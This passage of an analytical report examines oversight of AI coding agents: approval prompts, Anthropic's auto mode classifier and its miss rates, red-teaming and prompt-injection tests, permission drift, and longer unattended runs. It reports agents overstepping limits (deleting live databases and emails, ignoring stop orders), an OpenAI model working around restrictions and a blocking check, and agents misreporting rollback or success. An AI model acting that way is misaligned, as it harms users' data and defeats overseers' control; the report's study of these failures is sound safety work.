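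Auto mode's 17% miss rate is partly the result of a choice to block fewer harmless actions. Its classifier has two stages, a fast filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower review cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful. At these rates, the filter alone would let through an average of 0.7 harmful actions a month and wrongly block about 850 harmless ones, while the full system would let through 1.7 and wrongly block about 40.

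The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic used real cases in which its agent had overstepped, which also makes it more relevant to ordinary work than a large collection of invented attacks.

Anthropic did use invented attacks to improve the classifier, in a two-week exercise with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and shared the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is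 good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been given. Anthropic acknowledges that neither overall rate is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot to develop Apollo's testing methods.

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

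These percentages are hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. They are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, the same percentages would mean slightly more harm per session in auto mode. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment in which professional testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

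Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no check at all, so the auto mode result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier. OpenAI's Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since replaced the version that Trajectory Labs tested.

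### The company's safety case, before and after

Before the change, the company's argument that its agent would rarely cause irreversible loss had two main premises about people. A developer approves every command apart from the read-only exceptions, and the developer stops at least 80% of the harmful ones, which keeps losses to the 2 a month that the company can tolerate. In auto mode, it needs these premises instead:

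- the classifier reviews every action that could cause irreversible loss;
- it misses at most 20% of the harmful ones;
- it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent;
- the measured miss rate holds for the kinds of action this agent takes;
- somebody competent responds when Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

The first premise depends on the company's working habits, because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. Developers would have to commit their work before starting the agent so that they could restore it from version control. The company can enforce this with a script, which is easier than making sure developers pay attention.

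Anthropic's figures for the miss rate are 11% on the testers' planted commands and 17% on real overstepping actions. If the company's agent attempts 10 harmful actions a month, 1.1 or 1.7 would get through, which is within the limit of 2. The margin is thin, though. At a 30% miss rate, the upper end of the plausible range, 3 would get through. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If the company's agent did 25% more work, it would attempt 12.5 harmful actions a month, and at a 17% miss rate 2.1 would get through.

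The classifier's independence from the agent is harder to establish. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier helps, because the agent can't pass on its reasoning. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that oversteps has often misread the user's wishes in a similar way. As with a human reviewer, the mistakes a better agent still makes may be the hardest to catch, so the company should measure the miss rate again whenever it changes the agent model, even if the classifier stays the same.

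The premise about new kinds of action has the least support. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not, and found a miss rate well above 17%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the rate at 81% over 128 scenarios. This shows that a miss rate measured on one set of actions can be badly wrong for another, though it isn't the rate for ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

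A classifier that judges only a command's text can miss harm in the code that the command runs, just as a person can when the approval prompt shows the command but not its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each command in a sandbox, reports the effects to an AI reviewer, and undoes the command if the reviewer rejects it. On a published set of coding tasks, 6.7% of the system's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. One of the six was auto mode, but with a different model as the classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. The system can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a sent message, so it runs without network access.

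Extending auto mode to other Claude apps raises the same validity problem. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures in its announcement cover only Claude Code. A company that also uses Claude to handle email would have no published miss rate for that work.

Under the last premise, Claude Code returns to manual approvals just after several of the agent's actions have been blocked, when the developer has probably not been following the session. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty when they took over an unfamiliar situation from a machine. The company could tell its developers to end such a session and read the log, rather than start approving commands.

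### Safer than typical clicking, and safe enough

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". The company's safety case requires that expected losses stay below a limit it has set, which this comparison alone cannot show.

A check can be much better than the average user and still fail the absolute test. At the testers' catch rate, 8.6 of the company's 10 harmful actions a month would get through. A classifier that let 4 through would be more than twice as safe but would still exceed the limit of 2. The more carelessly people approve actions, the easier it is to show that the classifier is safer than they are, but that doesn't reduce the company's losses.

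The comparison also changes only the reviewer, and so only the catch rate d in the formula for expected harm, while the number of actions N and the severity S stay the same. But companies remove prompts partly so that agents can work more. If the classifier misses 17% and the agent does five times as much work, 8.5 harmful actions get through each month, about as many as when developers were clicking through the prompts. The company's losses stay about the same, though the extra work may make the change worthwhile.

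An automated check doesn't have to outperform a person to be adequate. For example, auto mode might catch fewer problems than a careful developer and still be safe enough for a practice project with nothing valuable in it.

Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which reflects this gap. A company that follows this advice needs a way to identify such changes before they run. It could write an ask rule that forces a prompt for database commands, since permission rules still apply before the classifier runs. But the prompt would go to the same developers whose inattention was the reason for auto mode.

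### The dispute over the human check

Anthropic's best argument for replacing the human check is that the realistic alternative is a distracted user or no check at all, since many users had already switched off the prompts. The classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more than the testers did. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team uses only auto mode.

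One objection is that Anthropic compared its automated check with how people habitually responded to approval prompts it had designed, not with trained reviewers. The result justifies replacing approvals that people click through inattentively, but it doesn't show that an automated check is better than well-organised human review.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi accept that overseers get tired and lose skills, and conclude that developers and employers should redesign the work. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate reviewers, separate the person who reviews from the person who benefits from the result, and plant known errors to find out who needs a break or retraining. Several of these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement is temporarily poor.

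They also worry about training agents on people's approvals. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so an agent rewarded for approvals may learn to write more plans like that. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

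Nobody has yet tested the full set of measures on people who oversee agents, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Even with the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people stopped only 76% of unsafe requests, less than the company needs. Combining human review with automated checks, which are also on Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's list, looks more promising. The classifier is weakest at judging what the user agreed to, which the user ought to know best, but the user still has to think about the question. In Yan's study, people who had asked for a prompt about certain kinds of action went on to approve two-thirds of the unrequested ones.

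Passi also wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, with Singh. They doubt that users can carry the burden of oversight, however well trained they are. To intervene in time, a user needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have control over it. Passi and Singh argue that products tend to offer pause buttons and approval prompts without enough of the knowledge and visibility that would make them useful. In one test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An auditor would have had to read all of them to check how the agents reached the answer.

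Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why checking only an agent's final answer isn't enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and its result fell within the accepted range by chance. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make such steps easy to trace. They want the companies that use agents to decide who can stop one, give those people time and training, and secure access to the records after an incident. Otherwise, they warn, users take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

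One objection is that auto mode moves some of the burden to the builder, although Anthropic's advice leaves the most dangerous changes with the user. A stronger objection is that assigning responsibility doesn't stop a harmful command. Even an organisation with excellent records and clear lines of authority needs a person or software to act in the seconds before a deletion, and Passi and Singh's measures mostly make that person or software more likely to succeed.

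In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI-assisted programming, provides some support for this concern. It finds that risks increase with an agent's authority and that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. It also finds that security changes in an important way when a person stops approving each step and reviews only the finished work, because flaws can then reach shared systems before anyone has checked them.

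Full autonomy often depends on an agent's settings, which makes it hard to ban. Jha and colleagues note that the same coding agent can need approval for every change in one setup and work unattended in another, so a rule against building such agents would have to govern how people use them. It would also forbid unattended work where little can go wrong. A rule that kept the approval prompts would preserve a check that Anthropic's testers mostly failed to perform. The case for a ban is strongest where one mistake would be catastrophic, since a classifier that misses 7% of harmful actions will eventually let one through. The company could apply the ban there alone by keeping the live database's password out of any session in which nobody approves the commands.

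## Widening permissions, by decision and by habit

Suppose the company keeps the live database's password out of sessions that run without command approval, but gives the agent write access to the database in sessions where a developer approves every command. Every prompt still appears, but the safety argument is weaker. A harmful command that the developer misses can now do more damage, some saved approvals date from when the agent had less access, and the agent has new ways to combine permitted actions into a result that nobody would have approved.

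### Write access to the live database

In the company's illustrative figures, the agent attempts 10 harmful actions a month, developers stop 9, and the one that gets through costs $1,000. Live access raised the average cost to $20,000, but the average doesn't show which actions cause the damage. Suppose one in twenty harmful actions targets the live database and costs $380,000 if it gets through, while the rest still cost $1,000. The agent then attempts an average of 0.5 harmful database commands a month and 9.5 other harmful actions. If developers catch 90% of both kinds, the expected monthly loss is about $20,000, nearly all of it from the database.

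The 90% catch rate was an assumption about commands that affect source code, and it may not hold for a live database. Volunteers in the conventional-prompt group of Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests. If developers caught harmful database commands at that rate, the expected loss would be about $105,000.

| Situation (illustrative) | Harmful actions that get through per month | Expected loss per month |
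|---|---|---|
| Source code only; developers catch 90% | 1 | $1,000 |
| Live database added; developers catch 90% of everything | 1 | $20,000 |
| Live database added; developers catch 45% of harmful database commands | 1.2 | $105,000 |
| As above, with a second, independent approver for database commands | 1.1 | $58,000 |

The company's safety case allows 2 harmful actions a month, and every row of the table meets that limit. The limit applies to the number of actions and not their cost, which made sense when each one cost about $1,000. To keep the expected loss under the equivalent $2,000 a month, developers would have to catch about 99.4% of harmful database commands. No experiment with people has found a catch rate close to that.

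The premise about recovery has also failed. Version control restores code but not customer records, so the company now depends on its backups. It would have to show that the backups exist, that they are recent, and that the agent cannot delete them.

A second approver roughly halves the expected loss, but only if the two developers' mistakes are independent. Read-only access would bring the expected loss back to about $1,000, plus whatever harm the agent could do by leaking the data. For rare and very expensive mistakes, limiting what the agent can reach helps much more than adding an approver.

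### Approvals from before the change

Some of the developers' approvals are already saved. Suppose a developer chose "don't ask again" for the command that runs the project's tests, while those tests used invented data. If somebody later puts the live database's password into the project's settings, the command still matches the saved rule, so it may start writing to customer records without a prompt.

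The developer approved this command when it could do less. The design by Hossain and colleagues, which checks again whenever a command's details change, would not help here because the details are the same. So the share of harmful actions that a developer reviews can fall even if nobody removes an approval step. One remedy is to delete saved approvals whenever the agent's access widens, since the people who gave them were judging a smaller risk.

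### Permitted steps and a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are visible in the proposed action itself, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by considering earlier steps too. Live data creates more opportunities for the cumulative kind. A developer investigating a slow query might approve exporting some customer rows to a file, then an hour later approve adding the project's files to a repository that outside contractors can read. Neither approval is careless by itself, but together they give customer records to the contractors.

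An agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs of permissions, and an eleventh permission adds ten more. A manager who asks only whether the new permission is acceptable by itself has not examined any of those ten pairs or any longer chains.

Software can track some of these chains. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from, then compares a proposed action with the user's original restriction. They tested it as a gate on two small open models under attack. Unauthorised actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs with one model, down from 52 without the gate, and in 7 of 120 with the other, down from 58. With the gate, each model failed 4 of the more than 100 legitimate tasks it had completed without the gate.

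In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The drop gives a rough idea of how much a check on single actions can miss, even when it is done by software, which doesn't get tired.

The results come from scripted attacks based on 24 templates, and the monitor normally had a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every uncertain action cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A company whose agent works through scripts, cloud services and database tools may have trouble collecting a complete record.

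### Losses with live access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for his software-business community, SaaStr, with a coding agent made by Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent so eleven times in capital letters. Those warnings were only instructions to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit's platform. SaaStr describes the agent's direct access to live data as the biggest problem. It had not realised that the development and live versions of its app shared a single database. A claim in a safety case that the agent worked only on a development copy would therefore have been false from the first day, even though nobody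 had decided to widen the agent's access.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway. The agent also said it had panicked after seeing empty query results, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the agent was wrong about the rollback. Most of the details come from Lemkin, the customer whose data was deleted, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

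Replit's main remedy was to narrow the agent's access by separating development databases from live ones. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. Without access to live records, an agent can't delete them even if it ignores every instruction, although it can still write faulty code that a user then publishes.

Amazon responded differently to an outage of one of its cloud services in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed parts of the report and, according to TechTarget, blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's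 own AI tools*, Amazon said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected" and called this an access control issue, "not an AI autonomy issue".

Permissions and autonomy are different, but a safety case that relies on approvals needs both to be as described. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The peer reviewer is the second approver in the company's example. This helps, but a missed mistake could still do as much damage as before.

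### Access that nobody decided to grant

Sometimes people hand over access without knowing how much they are giving. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted live data belonging to PocketOS, whose customers are mostly car rental companies. It used a token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. The founder, Crane, says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company didn't know the token could also delete its storage at the cloud provider Railway.

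The deletion took nine seconds, and the latest backup available to PocketOS was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports, extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Finding the problem beforehand would have required testing what the token could do, because an audit of what PocketOS meant to allow would have found nothing wrong.

More often, access grows because users get tired of prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Some of these rules are very broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever script it receives. Anthropic considers the two kinds essentially equivalent in practice. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are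 shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of users with an almost unlimited rule is either about 48% or about 24%. Anthropic also reports growth of roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Beyond these rules, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the prompts or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command. Those choices are very different, since the second may cover only a harmless test command. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these may have run in a closed-off environment where little could go wrong, but Anthropic does not report those separately. Anthropic had a reason to show how little people use the prompts, but the figures are probably reliable as counts because they come from settings rather than opinions.

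Suppose half the company's developers have a rule allowing Python, and half of the harmful actions would run through Python. A quarter of the harmful actions then skip review. Even if developers catch 90% of the rest, 3.25 get through each month instead of 1, which exceeds the limit of 2. The rule also makes the database password more dangerous, because a Python script can use it to change the database without any prompt.

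Auto mode suspends such broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who leaves auto mode to do so may get the old Python rule back, and the change they wanted to review could run without their approval. The company would need to remove the rules before it could rely on manual review.

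### What experienced users do instead of approving

Settings show what users allow but not how they supervise the agent afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on Anthropic's models. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

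Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause. Users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks may also have contributed. A company that reviewed its safety case only when the model changed would have missed this gradual increase.

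Anthropic interprets the figures on approvals and interruptions as a change in how people oversee agents. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the company's developers have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the important question is whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

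The figures are also consistent with people having largely stopped checking. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but a user with automatic approval can only interrupt it, so interruptions should rise even if users become less vigilant. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may come from the product's default settings.

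The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or changed their requirements. Stopping a harmful action is not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

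Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees this as people granting more autonomy and getting better results. That may well be right, but if more interruptions can indicate active monitoring and fewer can indicate a better agent, a company can't judge from the number of interruptions whether its oversight still works. It would learn more by planting test commands in automatically approved sessions.

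Speed is a problem for the more optimistic reading. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so to stop it, a person monitoring the agent would have had to be watching at the right moment and react almost immediately. Monitoring works much better for mistakes that develop slowly, such as a bad approach to a task, than for a single destructive command.

Anthropic's data on other agents suggest that most actions are not destructive in that way. In a sample of almost a million actions that agents took through tools, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A model classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement. If the same rate of irreversible actions held for the company, 80 of its 10,000 actions a month would be irreversible.

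### Drift inside an organisation

Individual habits add up within a company, where the people who set the rules are under the same pressure as those who follow them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how this could happen inside a company that develops advanced AI and uses coding agents on its own software. It applies three established safety analysis methods, including the functional resonance analysis method, which looks for accidents that result from ordinary variation in people's work, without any single part failing.

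One of the resulting patterns is called "correlated control drift". Over weeks and months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while agents produce more code, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures (productivity, tiresome alerts and growing trust) and reduce the margin of safety.

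The correlation matters because increases in the checks' miss rates multiply. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, 1 in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each miss rate rises to 20%, 8 in 1,000 do, an eightfold increase, though the team in charge of each check sees only its own rate double.

Reviews can become less thorough without anybody changing a rule. A reviewer with 20 hours a week has 12 minutes for each of 100 changes, but only 6 minutes for each of 200. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect as on those where they missed it. Those were small exercises, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that doubling the volume could matter a great deal. More time doesn't fix a second problem, which Carlucci and colleagues describe. Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation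 alongside its code, which leads them to confirm what the agent meant to do rather than judge the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for someone whose job is to notice the drift. They found that AI developers' published safety frameworks describe access rules and sandboxes but name no role for keeping the underlying policies up to date. Code review examines individual changes, so it doesn't show how far the policies have moved in total. The frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The researchers stress that such people may exist without appearing in public documents.

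Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public materials, although the functional resonance method is meant for direct observation of how people work. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns, and the researchers discarded two as unrealistic or as ordinary software-quality problems. They have not confirmed that any of the remaining patterns occurs in practice. Anthropic's settings data give some support to the claim that exceptions accumulate, at least among users of one product, but don't show whether AI developers' own staff behave the same way or whether monitoring rules disappear.

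The study is more useful as a guide to what a company should measure. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the time between an alert and someone intervening. They also state a requirement that fits the company's database well. If an agent's autonomy or capability goes beyond what the safeguards were designed for, the organisation must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent to what they cover. The company could start by listing every saved rule and every credential the agent can use, with the date, who added it and what it can actually reach.

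## Longer unattended runs and more agents per supervisor

A dated list of rules and credentials would show the company what its agent can reach, but not how much the agent does before anyone looks. Suppose a developer gives the agent a task at six in the evening and reads the result at nine the next morning. Overnight, a classifier may check each command, but nobody judges what the commands add up to. Damage done at seven in the evening could spread for fourteen hours before the developer sees it.

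### How small risks add up

Let q be the chance that a single action does harm that no person or automated check stops. If every action carries the same chance, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n actions does harm at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.5% for a run of 50 actions and 39% for a run of 5,000.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, q = p · (1 − c·d). In the company's illustration, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and developers review everything and catch 90% of harmful actions, so q is 1 in 10,000. But nobody reviews anything overnight. Without an automated check, q rises to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one uncaught harmful action in 5,000 actions is more than 99%. With a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode did on real overstepping actions, that chance is about 57%. Reducing it to 0.5% would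 require a q of about one in a million.

A hundred separate runs of 50 actions also carry a combined risk of 39%, so length alone doesn't create the risk. But a developer who checks the work after each short run can stop it or fix the cause of a problem within 50 actions, which a developer who checks once in the morning can't do.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to whether agents complete their tasks. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. A company therefore can't base a safe run length on the length of task that an agent usually completes.

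### When the actions are not independent

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of calls to online services, shows how wrong the independence assumption can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual segments, so if failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark grades chains. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early segments tends to handle the later ones too.

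When failures cluster like this, the formula overestimates how many runs go wrong and underestimates how much harm each of those runs does. Suppose nine runs in ten are harmless, and in the tenth each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing unstopped harm. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per action, but only about 10% of 5,000-action runs now do any harm, and those average five harmful actions each. Ten trial runs would all be clean about 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the actions were independent. A clean short trial is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly concludes that runs tend to go either well or very badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

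In a long run, later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It changed the name on its own administrator account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check on single actions might have stopped the name change, but it would not have flagged the waiting.

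Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run and typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In a ten-hour overnight run, that would mean an error in the second hour, followed by almost seven hours of work built on it. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents to their state before the error would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have repeated the same faulty plan.

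These proportions may not hold for overnight work, since many of the runs had only about 10 to 30 steps. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often runs fail.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how longer runs invalidated the company's existing evidence. OpenAI had designed an internal model to work autonomously for very long periods and had made it available for limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then did some things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

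Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes it got past the restriction. In one evaluation, the user had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on took submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, found a way to publish there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task and worked around a check that had blocked it. It told the user what it was doing.

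OpenAI's earlier evidence relied on the unstated premise that a blocked model gives up, which was true at the time. A restriction that stops one attempt may not stop many. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred succeeded.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this during long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory rather than one action at a time, and that can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

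To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity, but it gives no miss rate. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the test is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones than Apollo Research's test of auto mode, which used unseen attacks.

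The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran. A safety case should probably rate such a near miss by what the command would have done.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false and the model should continue. The safety argument therefore relies on human review again, as it does when auto mode goes back to manual approvals.

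In July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI can only report circumvention it has noticed.

The reassessment came after the incidents rather than before the change that led to them. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to include limited use with close monitoring. That is a good argument about surprises, but it is less convincing about run length, because OpenAI knew it had designed this model to work for much longer than its predecessors. Limited use also doesn't make every mistake reversible. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries. The leak in this case was a useful idea, but if it had been customer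 records, OpenAI could not have taken those back either.

### Rules in the agent's memory and rules in the software

An agent can also stop following an instruction during a run without trying to get around it. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case in posts on X, reproduced in Willison (2026). She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. Within about three minutes, she asked from her phone what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. The agent continued until she ran to the computer it was running on and ended its processes.

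Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of her emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that it tried to delete them.

Yue believes the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model's working memory is full. She attributes the compaction to the size of her inbox. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

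*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction, and a model can agree that it remembers something whether or not it does.

In either case, the approval rule existed only as text in the model's input. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but a test that never triggers compaction can't show whether an instruction survives it. A company that tried its agent on half-hour tasks before letting it work all night would have the same gap in its testing.

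The agent's remedy had the same weakness. Windows Central reports that the agent saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. An approval rule that the harness enforces, like Claude Code's ask rules, doesn't depend on what the model's input contains. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes this arrangement, in which an application's specification lists the actions that need review and the surrounding software enforces the pause for review. Turan, whose simulation of tired reviewers came up earlier, calls the two kinds of oversight "cooperative" and "enforced", and describes part of his own tool as cooperative.

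An enforced rule is as strong at the five-thousandth action as at the fifth. But a persistent agent may find another way to the same result, as OpenAI's model did, and the person who gets the approval prompt may approve it without reading it. Yue could have avoided both problems by giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them.

The distinction also applies to stopping an agent. Yue's messages went to the model, which could ignore them, while ending the processes worked whatever the model did. If the company's safety case claims that a developer can interrupt the agent, the developer needs a control that is outside the model and works from wherever the developer is.

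### More output than people can review

A developer who didn't watch a run has to judge it from what the agent produced. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers who reviewed an agent's work afterwards relied on shortcuts. They treated the plan as a guide to what the agent had done, took test results as a sign that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest.

The agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for checking the work. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 coding-agent sessions from real work, 42% of which spanned more than a day. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check, such as a test, after the last edit. Agents also marked 322 to-do items complete after making edits, 186 of them without any check in between. The sessions come from a single small collection, so the rates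 may differ elsewhere, but the company shouldn't accept "done" in a morning summary as evidence that the work succeeded.

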